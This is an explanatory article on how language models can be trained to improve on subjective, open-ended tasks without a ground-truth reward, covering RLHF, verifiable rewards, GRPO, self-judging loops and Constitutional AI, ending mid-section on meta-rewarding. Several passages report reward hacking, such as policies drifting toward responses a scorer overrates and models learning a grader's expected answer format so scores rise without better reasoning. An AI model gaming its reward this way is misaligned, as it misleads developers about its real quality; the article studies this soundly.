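# AI self-improvement in subjective and open-ended tasks: learning without a ground-truth reward

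## What is the problem of reward without ground truth?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text, which lets it write answers, essays and computer code. After initial training on existing text, developers improve the model partly through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The model produces responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. This has worked best in mathematics and programming, where software can do the scoring. Software cannot establish that a short story is good or that advice is wise, so a model that is to improve itself at such tasks needs another source of scores.

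Subjective and open-ended tasks lack ground truth, which is a fact, independent of the model and of whoever judges the response, that determines whether the response is right or good. The problem of reward without ground truth is how to train a model when the training program has no access to such a fact, and how anyone could know that the model has improved.

### An integral and a short story

Suppose a user asks a model for the integral of x cos x. If the model answers x sin x + cos x, a short program can differentiate the answer, get x cos x, and award a point without an answer key or a mathematician. The program rejects x sin x − cos x just as quickly, even if the wording around it is confident.

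Suppose a user wants a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, makes friends with a seal and returns home. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gave this prompt to illustrate what users of OpenAI's models asked for. Software can count the words, confirm that a bear and a seal appear, and catch spelling mistakes, but a bad story can pass all of these tests. Readers have to judge whether the friendship is touching or the ending is disappointing, and they may disagree.

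### How a reward trains a model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt x, it assigns each possible response y a probability π(y|x). The reward is the number that training is meant to raise.

For open-ended requests, developers usually get that number through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues used it in three steps to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the team trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number predicting what people would prefer. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to raise the policy's average score from the reward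 model.

The reward model learns from comparisons. It sets the probability that a person prefers response a to response b at σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance; a lead of one point means 73%. Only the gaps between scores matter, so the scale has no natural zero and no mark above which a story counts as good. Training then maximizes

average of r(x,y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

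The second term is a penalty, weighted by β, that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the policy as it was before this stage of training. It keeps the policy's responses close to those the reward model can score sensibly.

RLHF shows that a learned reward can improve a model on tasks where software can't check the output. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, and they even preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. But Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the reward reflected the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

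A verifiable reward replaces the learned predictor with a fixed check, such as a known answer or a suite of tests that code must pass. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a training recipe for open language models, named this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The objective is the same as in RLHF, but the reward is typically 1 if the response passes and 0 if it fails. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the areas that naturally suit RLVR: mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions that a database can answer, and games with a winner.

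Verifiable rewards can still be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies checkers that sometimes reject correct answers or accept wrong ones, and derives corrections that use the rates of these errors. Such rates can be defined only where there is a right answer, so a judge of short stories has none unless someone first decides whose opinion is correct.

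### Four responses to one prompt

A reward still has to become a change in the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a simple way to do this in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy answers the same prompt several times, and the algorithm rates each response only against the others in its group. The advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

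Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. PPO, the older algorithm behind InstructGPT, needs an extra network to estimate the expected score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, so it doesn't need that network.

Here are four invented responses to the integral of x cos x:

| Response | Its derivative | Reward | Advantage |
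|---|---|---|---|
| x sin x + cos x | x cos x | 1 | +1.73 |
| x sin x − cos x | x cos x + 2 sin x | 0 | −0.58 |
| x sin x | x cos x + sin x | 0 | −0.58 |
| ½x² sin x | x sin x + ½x² cos x | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct response gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.73. (*OR Else* (2026) notes that the figures depend on how the standard deviation is defined; the other common definition gives 1.5 for the correct response and −0.5 for each wrong one.) If two of the four had been right, each correct response would have received only +1. Dividing by the standard deviation thus gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always gets right or wrong, a side effect noted in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). If all four responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing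 from the prompt. *RePO* (2025) tries to fix this limitation.

The same arithmetic applies to stories. If a reward model gives four bear-and-seal stories 7, 6, 6 and 5 points, their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Scores of 6.01, 6.00, 6.00 and 5.99 give the same advantages, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that some implementations add to the denominator. The formula doesn't distinguish a real difference in quality from noise in the scoring, and if all four stories are dull, the least dull one is still reinforced just as strongly. This does no harm with the integral, where a reward of 1 means that the answer is correct, but the stories have no such check, so training depends entirely on the reward model's judgment.

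*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) showed how much a model can improve when its answers can be checked reliably. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on mathematics, code and logic, rewarding only correct results and a fixed layout, with no human examples of reasoning. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training took 10,400 steps with 512 responses each, or more than five million responses in total, which is too many for people to grade, so the check has to be automatic.

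### What training needs and what exists

Training needs a check V(x,y), a number that a computer can produce quickly and with little compute for any response the policy writes. Developers want to raise true quality, Q(x,y). For the integral, V and Q are nearly the same. For the story, Q is latent. People's opinions bear on it, but no instrument measures it. Training therefore raises the average of V, although the goal is to raise the average of Q. A measurable V that stands in for Q is called a proxy reward, and a reward model's score is one example.

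To be useful, a proxy only has to rank the policy's own responses in roughly the right order. Where V ranks a worse response above a better one, the update makes the model worse at that prompt while the training reward goes up. Over long training, the policy tends to find these overrated responses and produce them more often, which is called reward hacking.

Tasks called "verifiable" can seldom be checked in full, and even in mathematics V leaves something out. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for its final answer and layout, but its written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the successor model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This made the text more readable but slightly reduced accuracy.

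DeepSeek was much more cautious with general requests, such as writing. It trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses, each judged by an earlier DeepSeek model. It then used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final reinforcement-learning stage, because more steps risked reward hacking. R1-Zero, by contrast, trained for 10,400 steps on checkable problems, which shows how lacking a V limits training in practice. *DeepSeek-R1* names writing as a task for which a dependable reward is hard to build, and calls scaling reinforcement learning to such tasks an open challenge.

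### A business plan, a medical explanation and a poem

Researchers often call all tasks outside mathematics and code "non-verifiable". The term covers three different situations, and a solution for one can be useless for another.

A business plan has a ground truth, but finding out whether the company makes money is expensive and can take five years. Luck also affects the result, so it is an unreliable measure of the plan's quality. Methods like GRPO need scores for several responses to the same prompt, but a firm can carry out only one plan. Slow feedback is a milder problem in domains where answers can be checked. DeepSeek made little use of large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because evaluating each attempt took too long. The sensible remedies for slow feedback are faster tests, better forecasts or waiting.

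The standard for a medical explanation to a patient is what qualified people would agree on. Many explanations are acceptable, so no single reference text can serve as the answer key, but competent doctors will recognize bad ones. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from tasks of this sort and uses a judge, a language model that scores responses, to apply a written checklist, or rubric. Expertise is scarce for these tasks, and more opinions from lay readers do not replace it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) observes that in open-ended writing, preferences from non-experts cannot certify expert quality.

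A poem is harder still to judge, because two attentive readers can know everything relevant about it and disagree without either being mistaken. No further fact would settle the disagreement, so waiting or hiring better readers will not help. True quality then depends on the reader, written Q_u(x,y) for reader u, and someone has to choose how to combine the readers' scores, even if the choice is a simple average. Suppose one poem gets 10 from one reader and 2 from another, while a blander poem gets 7 from both. The averages are 6 and 7, so training on them favours the blander poem.

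Preference data do not show which of these situations produced them. The contractors who labelled the training data for InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Some of the disagreement must have come from carelessness or ignorance, which better labelling would reduce, and some from differences in taste, which it would not. A reward model trained on these labels gives each response a single score, whatever the source of the disagreement. Most real requests also combine these situations. In the explanation for the patient, the dose is a checkable fact, the choice of which risks to mention requires a doctor's judgment, and the right degree of bluntness depends on the patient.

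### What counts as self-improvement

Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, define self-improvement as a process in which a model repeatedly improves its own capabilities without continuous human supervision. The process must be autonomous, with no person labeling or correcting along the way, and continuous, with each round building on the last. The definition allows teacher models and external verifiers. It suits a survey of automation but is too broad for the question of ground truth, because a model can meet it while learning everything from a better-informed source.

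Under a narrower definition, a model improves itself to the extent that its training signal comes from its own responses and its own judgments of them, or from users' reactions to those responses and their real-world results. Many systems also keep an anchor, a source of correction from outside the training loop, such as a fixed set of human labels.

Training by a stronger teacher falls outside the definition. DeepSeek used R1's reasoning to train several smaller models, which became much better reasoners, but the ability came from R1. This method can't improve the strongest model, which has no stronger teacher. R1-Zero is a mixed case. DeepSeek describes its progress as "self-evolution", and the model generated all the reasoning it learned from, but the reference answers came from outside. R1's helpfulness reward came closer to self-judgement, because the model that judged the pairs and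 the policy being trained were descended from the same base model.

"Self-improvement" can also mean recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a more capable successor with new code, new training methods or a new architecture. In the narrower sense, people choose the training procedure and only the model's parameters change. The two senses overlap in automated AI research, because the system has to choose promising research questions and there is no ready way to check its choices.

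### Why the problem matters now

Much of what people want from language models is among the hardest work to check. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, which studied conversations up to mid-2025, found that three-quarters of them concerned practical guidance, information or writing. Only 4.2% of messages involved programming, according to United Nations University's summary of the study, *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that the same three uses still led a year later, when ChatGPT had more than a billion users.

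These figures need some discounting because requests for information often have checkable answers, and the 2026 data exclude accounts managed by organizations. Use also varies by product. Coding was the top use of Anthropic's model Claude in February 2026, at 35%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. Still, guidance and writing make up a large share of requests, and the responses are hard to grade with an answer key.

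Progress has been fastest on tasks with answer keys. *Aligning Autoresearch*, from October 2026, credits reinforcement learning with much of the recent advance in mathematics, code and reasoning, and notes that models optimized without a verifier tend to write fluent but poor prose, often called "AI slop". In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether skill gained on checkable problems carries over to other tasks, using a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They held the training algorithm and the number of prompts (5,000) fixed and varied the prompts and the source of the reward. The table shows two of their runs. MATH500 is a set of mathematics problems. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to open-ended requests over those of a reference model, with a correction for length.

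| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics prompts, answer checker | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Training with the answer checker alone raised the conversational score from 4.3% to 29.9%, so some skill did carry over. But a model that other researchers had trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions, from many fields, reached only 30.3%.

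The mathematics result is more surprising. The reward model was given no reference answers, yet it produced almost the same gain in mathematics as the checker did. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may encode something about correctness. If so, a substitute for ground truth can still provide some information about which answers are correct.

The 61.2% figure is also a proxy, because a language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, did the judging. A model trained to score well with one automatic scorer may score well with another because of features that no reader values. On a second benchmark, the advantage held after a correction for length and formatting, at 77.0% against 62.8%. This rules out the most obvious of those features as the explanation, but not the others.

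## Can a model learn anything from its own judgement?

A reward model provides information from outside the policy because it learned from comparisons that people or other models supplied. Suppose instead that a model writes several bear-and-seal stories and trains on the one it rates highest, with no feedback from a reader or a program. A theorem from information theory seems to rule out any benefit from this procedure, but it has sometimes helped in experiments.

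### The data processing inequality

Mutual information, written I(A;B), is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. The data processing inequality concerns chains of variables. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(Z;X) ≤ I(Y;X)

Editing a blurred photograph can make a face easier to recognize, but it can't recover a detail that the camera never recorded.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, apply the theorem to a model that trains on its own output. Let X be the capability that the model should acquire, Pₜ its parameters in round t, and Dₜ the training data it generates in that round. The next parameters, Pₜ₊₁, depend on Pₜ and Dₜ. The data depend only on Pₜ and random sampling, so they hold nothing about X that Pₜ lacks, and therefore

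I(Pₜ₊₁;X) ≤ I(Pₜ,Dₜ;X) = I(Pₜ;X)

If X is the taste of a group of readers, the model's parameters never hold more information about that taste than they did before the first round. This holds for every data generation method and training algorithm, even if the model writes long critiques of its own stories.

The proof assumes that generation and training use no signal about X apart from Pₜ, and that the random noise is independent of X. Fresh human data, environment feedback or a fixed verifier independent of the current model would each break the first assumption, according to *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026). The program that checks a proposed integral by differentiating it also breaks this assumption. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give the example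 of a chess system that learns by playing itself. It generates essentially all of the games, but the rules of chess determine who won, so information still enters from outside.

A frozen copy of the starting model is a weaker kind of outside judge. It can preserve knowledge that the policy would otherwise lose during training, but the whole process still can't exceed the starting model's knowledge. A developer who reads the stories after each round and stops when they get worse also supplies a little outside information about X, even if no human label enters the training data.

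The inequality sets an upper limit, and a model can end up far below it. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics for 15 rounds. Its accuracy peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. According to the paper's appendix, this run checked answers against the ground truth, so the model was receiving outside information and the inequality can't explain the decline.

Training a model to imitate all of its own output does nothing to improve it. Zenil and colleagues show that a successor R trained on unfiltered samples from a policy π minimizes H(π) + KL(π ‖ R). The entropy H(π) is fixed, and the KL term is zero when R equals π, so the ideal result of the training is the same model. Any gain has to come from treating some responses as better than others.

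### Knowledge that a model recognizes but seldom uses

Zenil and colleagues also explain why the ceiling matters less than it first appears. Suppose a learner has a list of eight entries, seven 0s and one 1, and must find the 1. The full list gives its position, which is 3 bits of information. A learner that has time to inspect only four entries gets 2 bits on average, while one that inspects seven gets all 3. The extra computation makes more of the same information usable without violating the theorem. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) similarly argues that classical measures of information assume an observer with unlimited computing power, so they miss what a limited learner can gain when a computation rearranges data it already has.

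In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) use this distinction to respond to the inequality. On their account, a model may contain "hidden knowledge" that it can recognize in a response but rarely uses when writing one. Self-improvement makes that knowledge easier to use, so the gain is computational rather than statistical.

The way language models write is a reason to expect them to have hidden knowledge. A model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Suppose it gives the first word "The" a probability of 60% and "Once" 40%. After "The", it divides its probability equally among three continuations, while after "Once" it gives a single continuation 100%. The most likely complete response then begins with "Once" and has a probability of 40%, compared with 20% for each of the others. Greedy decoding, which always picks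 the most likely next token, starts with "The" and misses that response. For a full-length response, finding the most likely sequence is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method solves every instance in a reasonable time. But computing the probability of an existing response only requires multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

Sharpening is training that makes a model produce more often the responses it already rates highly. Huang and colleagues write the goal as

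π̂(x) ≈ the response y that maximizes r_self(y|x)

where r_self is a self-reward computed from the base model alone. It could be the model's verdict as a judge, its confidence, or its agreement with itself in a majority vote. Their proofs use the simplest choice, the log-probability log π(y|x) that the base model assigns to the whole response.

They analyse two ways to reach this goal. The first draws N responses to each prompt and trains the model to imitate the one with the highest self-reward. The second uses the reinforcement learning objective from RLHF, with the self-reward in place of the reward model's score. Its exact solution is proportional to π(y|x) raised to the power 1 + 1/β, where β is the weight of the KL penalty. With β = 1, training squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. Three responses that began at 50%, 30% and 20% end at about 66%, 24% and 11%.

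The order of the three responses stays the same, so if the model's most likely story is a bad one, this form of sharpening makes it more common. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that it is also possible to sample from such a "power distribution" without training, but that this takes substantially more computation for each response. Sharpening does most of that computation once, during training.

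The base model must already give good responses some probability, because it can't select a response it never writes. A hundred samples will include a response with a probability of 1 in 100 63% of the time, but will almost certainly miss one with a probability of 1 in a million. Huang and colleagues measure how well the base model covers good responses with a coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of 1/π(y*|x), where y* is the base model's most likely response to prompt x. They prove that in the worst case the number of samples needed grows at least roughly in proportion to this coefficient. Their second method can do better by deliberately exploring unusual responses, but only when the set of possible models has a suitable structure.

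Coverage gets worse as responses get longer. If a model gives each token of its most likely response a probability of 90%, a response of 100 tokens has a probability of about 1 in 38,000, and sampling would almost never produce a particular story of 1,000 tokens. Huang and colleagues therefore also analyse a looser goal that accepts responses almost as likely as the most likely one.

In experiments with seven models and six tasks, choosing the most likely of 50 responses often beat greedy decoding. On a set of mathematics problems, Phi3.5-Mini tended to give its correct answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones. Training on the selected responses also helped on the model-task combinations where it was tried. These tasks tested reasoning, where a probable answer has a fair chance of being correct. In fiction, a probable story is a predictable one, so there is much less reason to expect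 likelihood to track quality. A model that grades stories at least applies a standard other than likelihood.

### The generation-verification gap

Whatever the self-reward is, someone still has to measure how much selection helps. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap for this purpose. Let J(f) be the average true quality of the responses from a generator f. A verifier g gives each response a score û, and a function w turns the score into a weight, for example 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. The gap is

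gap(f,g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

where f[w(û_g)] is the generator's distribution of responses after the weighting. In self-improvement f and g are the same model, and the gap is the quality gained when the model selects among its own responses, compared with taking one at random.

Selection improves the model only if three conditions hold. The responses must vary in quality, since there is nothing to choose between identical stories. The verification must be informative, so that better responses tend to get larger weights. The update must be faithful, meaning the trained model's average quality is close to that of the selected responses. If the training error is at most ε, the model improves by at least the gap minus ε.

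Take a model that writes a good story with probability p. It writes two stories independently, and its judge picks one. If both are good or both are bad, the choice makes no difference. If exactly one is good, the judge picks it with probability a. The chosen story is then good with probability

p² + 2p(1−p)a = p + (2a−1)p(1−p)

so the gap is (2a−1)p(1−p). With p = 0.2, exactly one of the two stories is good 32% of the time. A judge with a = 0.7 raises the share of good stories from 20% to 26.4%. With a = 0.5 the judge is tossing a coin and nothing changes. With a = 0.4 it prefers the worse story more often than not, and the share falls to 16.8%.

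The factor p(1−p) reflects the need for varied responses. It is zero if every story the model writes is good, or if none are, however well the model would recognize a good story.

If a stayed at 0.7 while the model retrained on its choices, the share of good stories would keep rising from 26.4% to 34%, then 43%, and eventually close to 100%. Real judges don't work like this, because their mistakes are not independent coin tosses. Suppose that 20% of a model's stories are good, 70% are dull and 10% are sentimental. The judge always prefers sentimental stories to good ones and good ones to dull ones. In each round the model writes pairs of stories and learns to reproduce the distribution of the winners exactly:

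| Rounds of training | Good | Dull | Sentimental | Judge's accuracy a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 70% | 10% | 88% |
| 1 | 32% | 49% | 19% | 72% |
| 2 | 42% | 24% | 34% | 41% |
| 3 | 37% | 6% | 57% | 9% |
| 4 | 18% | 0.3% | 81% | 0.4% |

The judge's preferences never change, but its accuracy falls because the dull stories, which it ranks correctly, disappear and the sentimental ones, which it overrates, replace them. After two rounds the share of good stories has doubled, but after four it is lower than at the start. High accuracy before training therefore doesn't guarantee that selection will still help a few rounds later.

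### What Song and colleagues found

Song and colleagues measured the gap in 2024 on base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 responses to every prompt and judged each response once. Depending on the method, the model labelled a response correct or incorrect, reasoned about it and gave it a score, or compared responses in a knockout tournament. Most of the work used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. The researchers calculated the true quality of the responses from the answer keys, which the models did not see while judging.

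The smallest models gained nothing from almost any form of judging, although they solved some of the problems. There were exceptions, such as the smallest Qwen-2 model, with half a billion parameters, which had a gap of 3.4 percentage points under one method. For larger models, the relative gap grew with the amount of computation used in pre-training, the initial training on existing text. The relative gap is the gain divided by the remaining room for improvement, so a model at 99% is not penalized for having only one point left to gain. The absolute gap showed no such trend.

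A growing relative gap doesn't prove that larger models judge themselves more accurately. In the two-story example, the relative gap is (2a−1)p, which increases with p even if a stays the same. Song and colleagues got better evidence by varying the generator and the verifier separately. Larger verifiers produced larger gaps when the generator was fixed, but larger generators produced smaller gaps when the verifier was fixed, because their errors were harder to detect. As a model that judges itself grows, it becomes a stronger verifier, but its errors also become harder to detect. This may explain why self-verification does not naturally improve with scale or with better generation, as *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports. In its experiments, training a model to verify improved its generation, but training it to generate did not improve its verification.

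Some tasks had almost no gap. On 3,610 trivia questions, the largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly, and judging its own answers added less than one percentage point. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned the fact in training or did not, and that reflection adds little. In four-by-four Sudoku, checking a completed grid is much easier than solving one, but only the largest models could check reliably enough to benefit. Checking added 17 points to the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2's accuracy of 9%, but nothing to the 7-billion version's.

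Repeating the process brought quickly diminishing returns. The researchers put four Qwen-1.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, through repeated rounds of judging and training on GSM8K. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. The models also became less likely to produce at least one correct answer in a large number of attempts, perhaps because they had rejected rare correct answers along with the wrong ones.

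After the first round, the two smaller models in this experiment scored higher than the gap could account for. They had learned to put their answers in the format that the scoring program expected. Someone who only compared scores before and after training would have mistaken this gain for better reasoning.

These findings are about models from 2024, and the limit for current ones need not be three rounds. The limit has a more general cause, which is that selection removes the differences in quality that the judge can detect and leaves those it can't.

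### What later theory guarantees

Some theoretical results since then seem more optimistic. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extended the analysis of sharpening to repeated rounds, with each response's log-probability under the current model as its reward. A round fails on a prompt if the trained model gives its own favourite response a probability of 50% or less. For a single round, they prove that in the worst case the failure rate is at least on the order of

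√(κ₀ log|Π| / n)

Here n is the number of training examples, |Π| is the number of models that training could produce, and κ₀ is the coverage coefficient of the starting model. A model that spreads its probability over many responses has a large κ₀, so one round may improve it little. Over repeated rounds, the influence of κ₀ shrinks exponentially, and the remaining error falls in proportion to 1/√n. The proof also assumes that the most probable response stays above a minimum probability and clearly more probable than the second.

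This guarantees that the model will settle on the response it rates highest, but not that this response is good. A model that ends up writing the same mediocre story every time satisfies the guarantee. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) has a similar limitation, because it defines the abilities of both solver and verifier by how uncertain the model is about its responses, so a confident mistake counts as a sign of ability.

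*Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a model improves steadily if it learns to give consistent outputs when the input changes but the task doesn't. This can remove errors that depend on how a question is worded, but not errors that appear under every wording, because those are already consistent.

### Is judging easier than making in matters of taste?

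Most evidence for the generation-verification gap comes from mathematics. The usual argument for it comes from computer science, where finding a solution can require a long search while checking one is quick. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, call this the computational gap. They distinguish it from the factual gap, between recalling a name and recognizing it in a list, and the aesthetic gap, between appreciating Shakespeare and writing like him. The three gaps can have different causes, so evidence for one is weak evidence for another.

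They taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models consistently learned to recognize a correct statement before they could supply the answer themselves. The two-story formula can reconcile this with the seemingly contradictory trivia result of Song and colleagues. When a model can recognize an answer but almost never produces it, p is close to zero and there is almost never a correct answer to select. Likewise, a model that answers 41% of trivia questions correctly may get most questions either always right or always wrong, so its answers to the same question rarely differ in correctness. Good recognition leads to self-improvement only when the model also produces the right answer some of the time.

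When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a new version, the models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. A model that accepts both answers can't choose between them when it acts as a judge.

Taste needs a different argument because there is no quick and exact check for it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which also measured the gap in fiction, argues informally that the gap should be especially large in creative work, because a writer has to search a huge space for something both good and new, while a reader only has to assess the result. The paper accepts that an approximate judge can raise expected quality but can't guarantee a correct output. Raising expected quality still requires a to be above one half. Novelty is also hard to judge, because a judge that sees one story at a time can't tell whether the model has written nearly the same story for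 every other user.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) identifies a more basic difference. Studies that find verification easier than generation compare producing a solution with checking it against a given standard. In mathematics the problem supplies that standard, but a judge of fiction has to work out what makes this particular story good, which is itself an act of generation. Generation can even be easier than verification. The paper cites a study in which language models were better at writing test oracles, which specify what a program should output, than at telling which oracles were correct. Yang and colleagues likewise report work suggesting that models are often no better at telling their own responses apart than at producing a good one.

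Still, some judges of fiction do better than chance. *LitBench* (2025) tested judges on pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum. Small and open-source language models judged poorly, but some leading commercial models were competitive with verifiers trained for the purpose. Human evaluation confirmed that a verifier that scored well on the benchmark could select better writing. This is the best evidence here that the aesthetic gap can be positive, but it is not evidence for a closed loop, because judging other writers' stories is easier for a model than finding flaws in its own. Song and colleagues found that written reasoning made verification more dependable in mathematics, but in *LitBench* training judges on another model's reasoning made them worse.

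When true quality depends on the reader, as with the poem, the formula needs a separate a for each reader. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) reviews studies in which even experts differed substantially about creative work. Suppose that two readers each like 20% of a model's stories, but not the same ones. If the judge agrees with the first reader at a = 0.7 and with the second at a = 0.4, one round of selection raises the share the first reader likes to 26.4% and lowers the second's to 16.8%. The average rises by only 1.6 points.

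No one can work out the judge's accuracy, a, from its verdicts alone. A judge with a = 0.4 can give scores that look as orderly as those from a judge with a = 0.7, and training will raise the scores in either case. Song and colleagues note that a small set of responses with ground-truth labels can make even a judge that is wrong more often than right useful, because the developer can use the labels to adjust how the scores become weights. In the two-story example, the developer would reverse the verdicts, which turns a = 0.4 into a = 0.6 and raises the share of good stories from 20% to 23.2% instead of lowering it to 16.8%. For fiction, the labels would have to come from readers. A few hundred comparisons might be enough to show whether the judge is right more often than wrong, but they would add information the model did not have, so the loop would no longer be closed.

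## What happens when a model grades its own answers?

A self-judging loop has four steps. The model writes several responses to each prompt. The same model then scores or compares them, following a different instruction. A training algorithm makes the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The updated model starts the next round, and in some systems it also becomes the new judge.

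With the bear-and-seal prompt, the model might write four stories, give them 4.3, 4.0, 3.7 and 3.3 points out of 5, and train on the first as the winner and the last as the loser. Many of these systems train with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs without a separate reward model. For a winner w and a loser l, DPO minimizes

−log σ( β [ log(π(w|x)/π_ref(w|x)) − log(π(l|x)/π_ref(l|x)) ] )

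This number falls as the policy raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, compared with the reference model. The scores only determine which responses form the pair, so a lead of 0.1 points trains the model the same way as one of 3 points.

### Constitutional AI

In an early form of self-judging, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (*Constitutional AI*, 2022) trained an assistant to avoid harmful responses without any human labels of harm. They started with a model already trained with RLHF to be helpful, and wrote a "constitution" of about ten principles for it.

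In the first stage, the model criticized and revised its own responses. When a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. When it was asked what was harmful about that response, it wrote that hacking the wifi invaded the neighbour's privacy. It was then asked to rewrite the response, and the new version advised against hacking the wifi. The team repeated this with randomly drawn principles and trained a model to imitate the final revisions.

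In the second stage, a language model judged which of two responses better followed a principle. A reward model learned from these judgments of harmlessness and from human labels of helpfulness, and stayed fixed during reinforcement learning. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels of harm.

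In the wifi example, the request for criticism drew on what Huang and colleagues call hidden knowledge. People still chose the standard, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge picking the principles in a fairly ad hoc way.

### Self-Rewarding Language Models

A fixed reward model can't improve along with the policy, so Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used the policy itself as the judge and updated it every round. They first produced model M1 by training Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 responses written by people and 1,630 examples of judging whose scores agreed with human rankings.

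For each new prompt, M1 wrote four responses and scored each one three times, awarding up to five points in total for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Training M1 with DPO on 3,964 pairs of highest- and lowest-scoring responses produced M2. M2 then generated and judged the 6,942 pairs used to train M3.

| Model | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 | Judge's agreement with human rankings | Average response length (characters) |
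|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| M2 | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| M3 | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The judge improved even though it received no new examples of judging, perhaps because judging is itself an instruction-following task. But the two self-judged rounds added only three points to its accuracy, after the human-ranked examples had raised it from 65.1% to 78.7%. The accuracy test used responses that people had written, so it is weak evidence of how well the model judged its own.

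The rising win rate should also be discounted somewhat, because responses more than doubled in length and the win rates are not corrected for this. Human readers also favoured the later models in blind comparisons on 50 prompts, but those readers were the paper's authors. The gains were smaller in mathematics and reasoning than in most other categories. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge individual reasoning steps instead.

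The training also used information from other models. A fixed Llama 2 chat model wrote the new prompts, and Anthropic's Claude 2 compared successive versions during training to help decide when to stop. The wording of the judging instruction also affected how well the model judged. Before any training in judging, the model agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time under the chosen wording and only 26.6% under another five-point scale.

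### Judging the judgements

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) argues that this loop is limited because it trains the model to write but not to judge. The paper adds a third role, the meta-judge, in which the same model compares two of its own judgements of a response. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four rounds. In each round, the model wrote seven responses to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every response 11 times. For each prompt, the meta-judge then compared judgements of the response whose scores varied most, and the researchers used DPO to train the model to prefer the better judgements over the worse ones.

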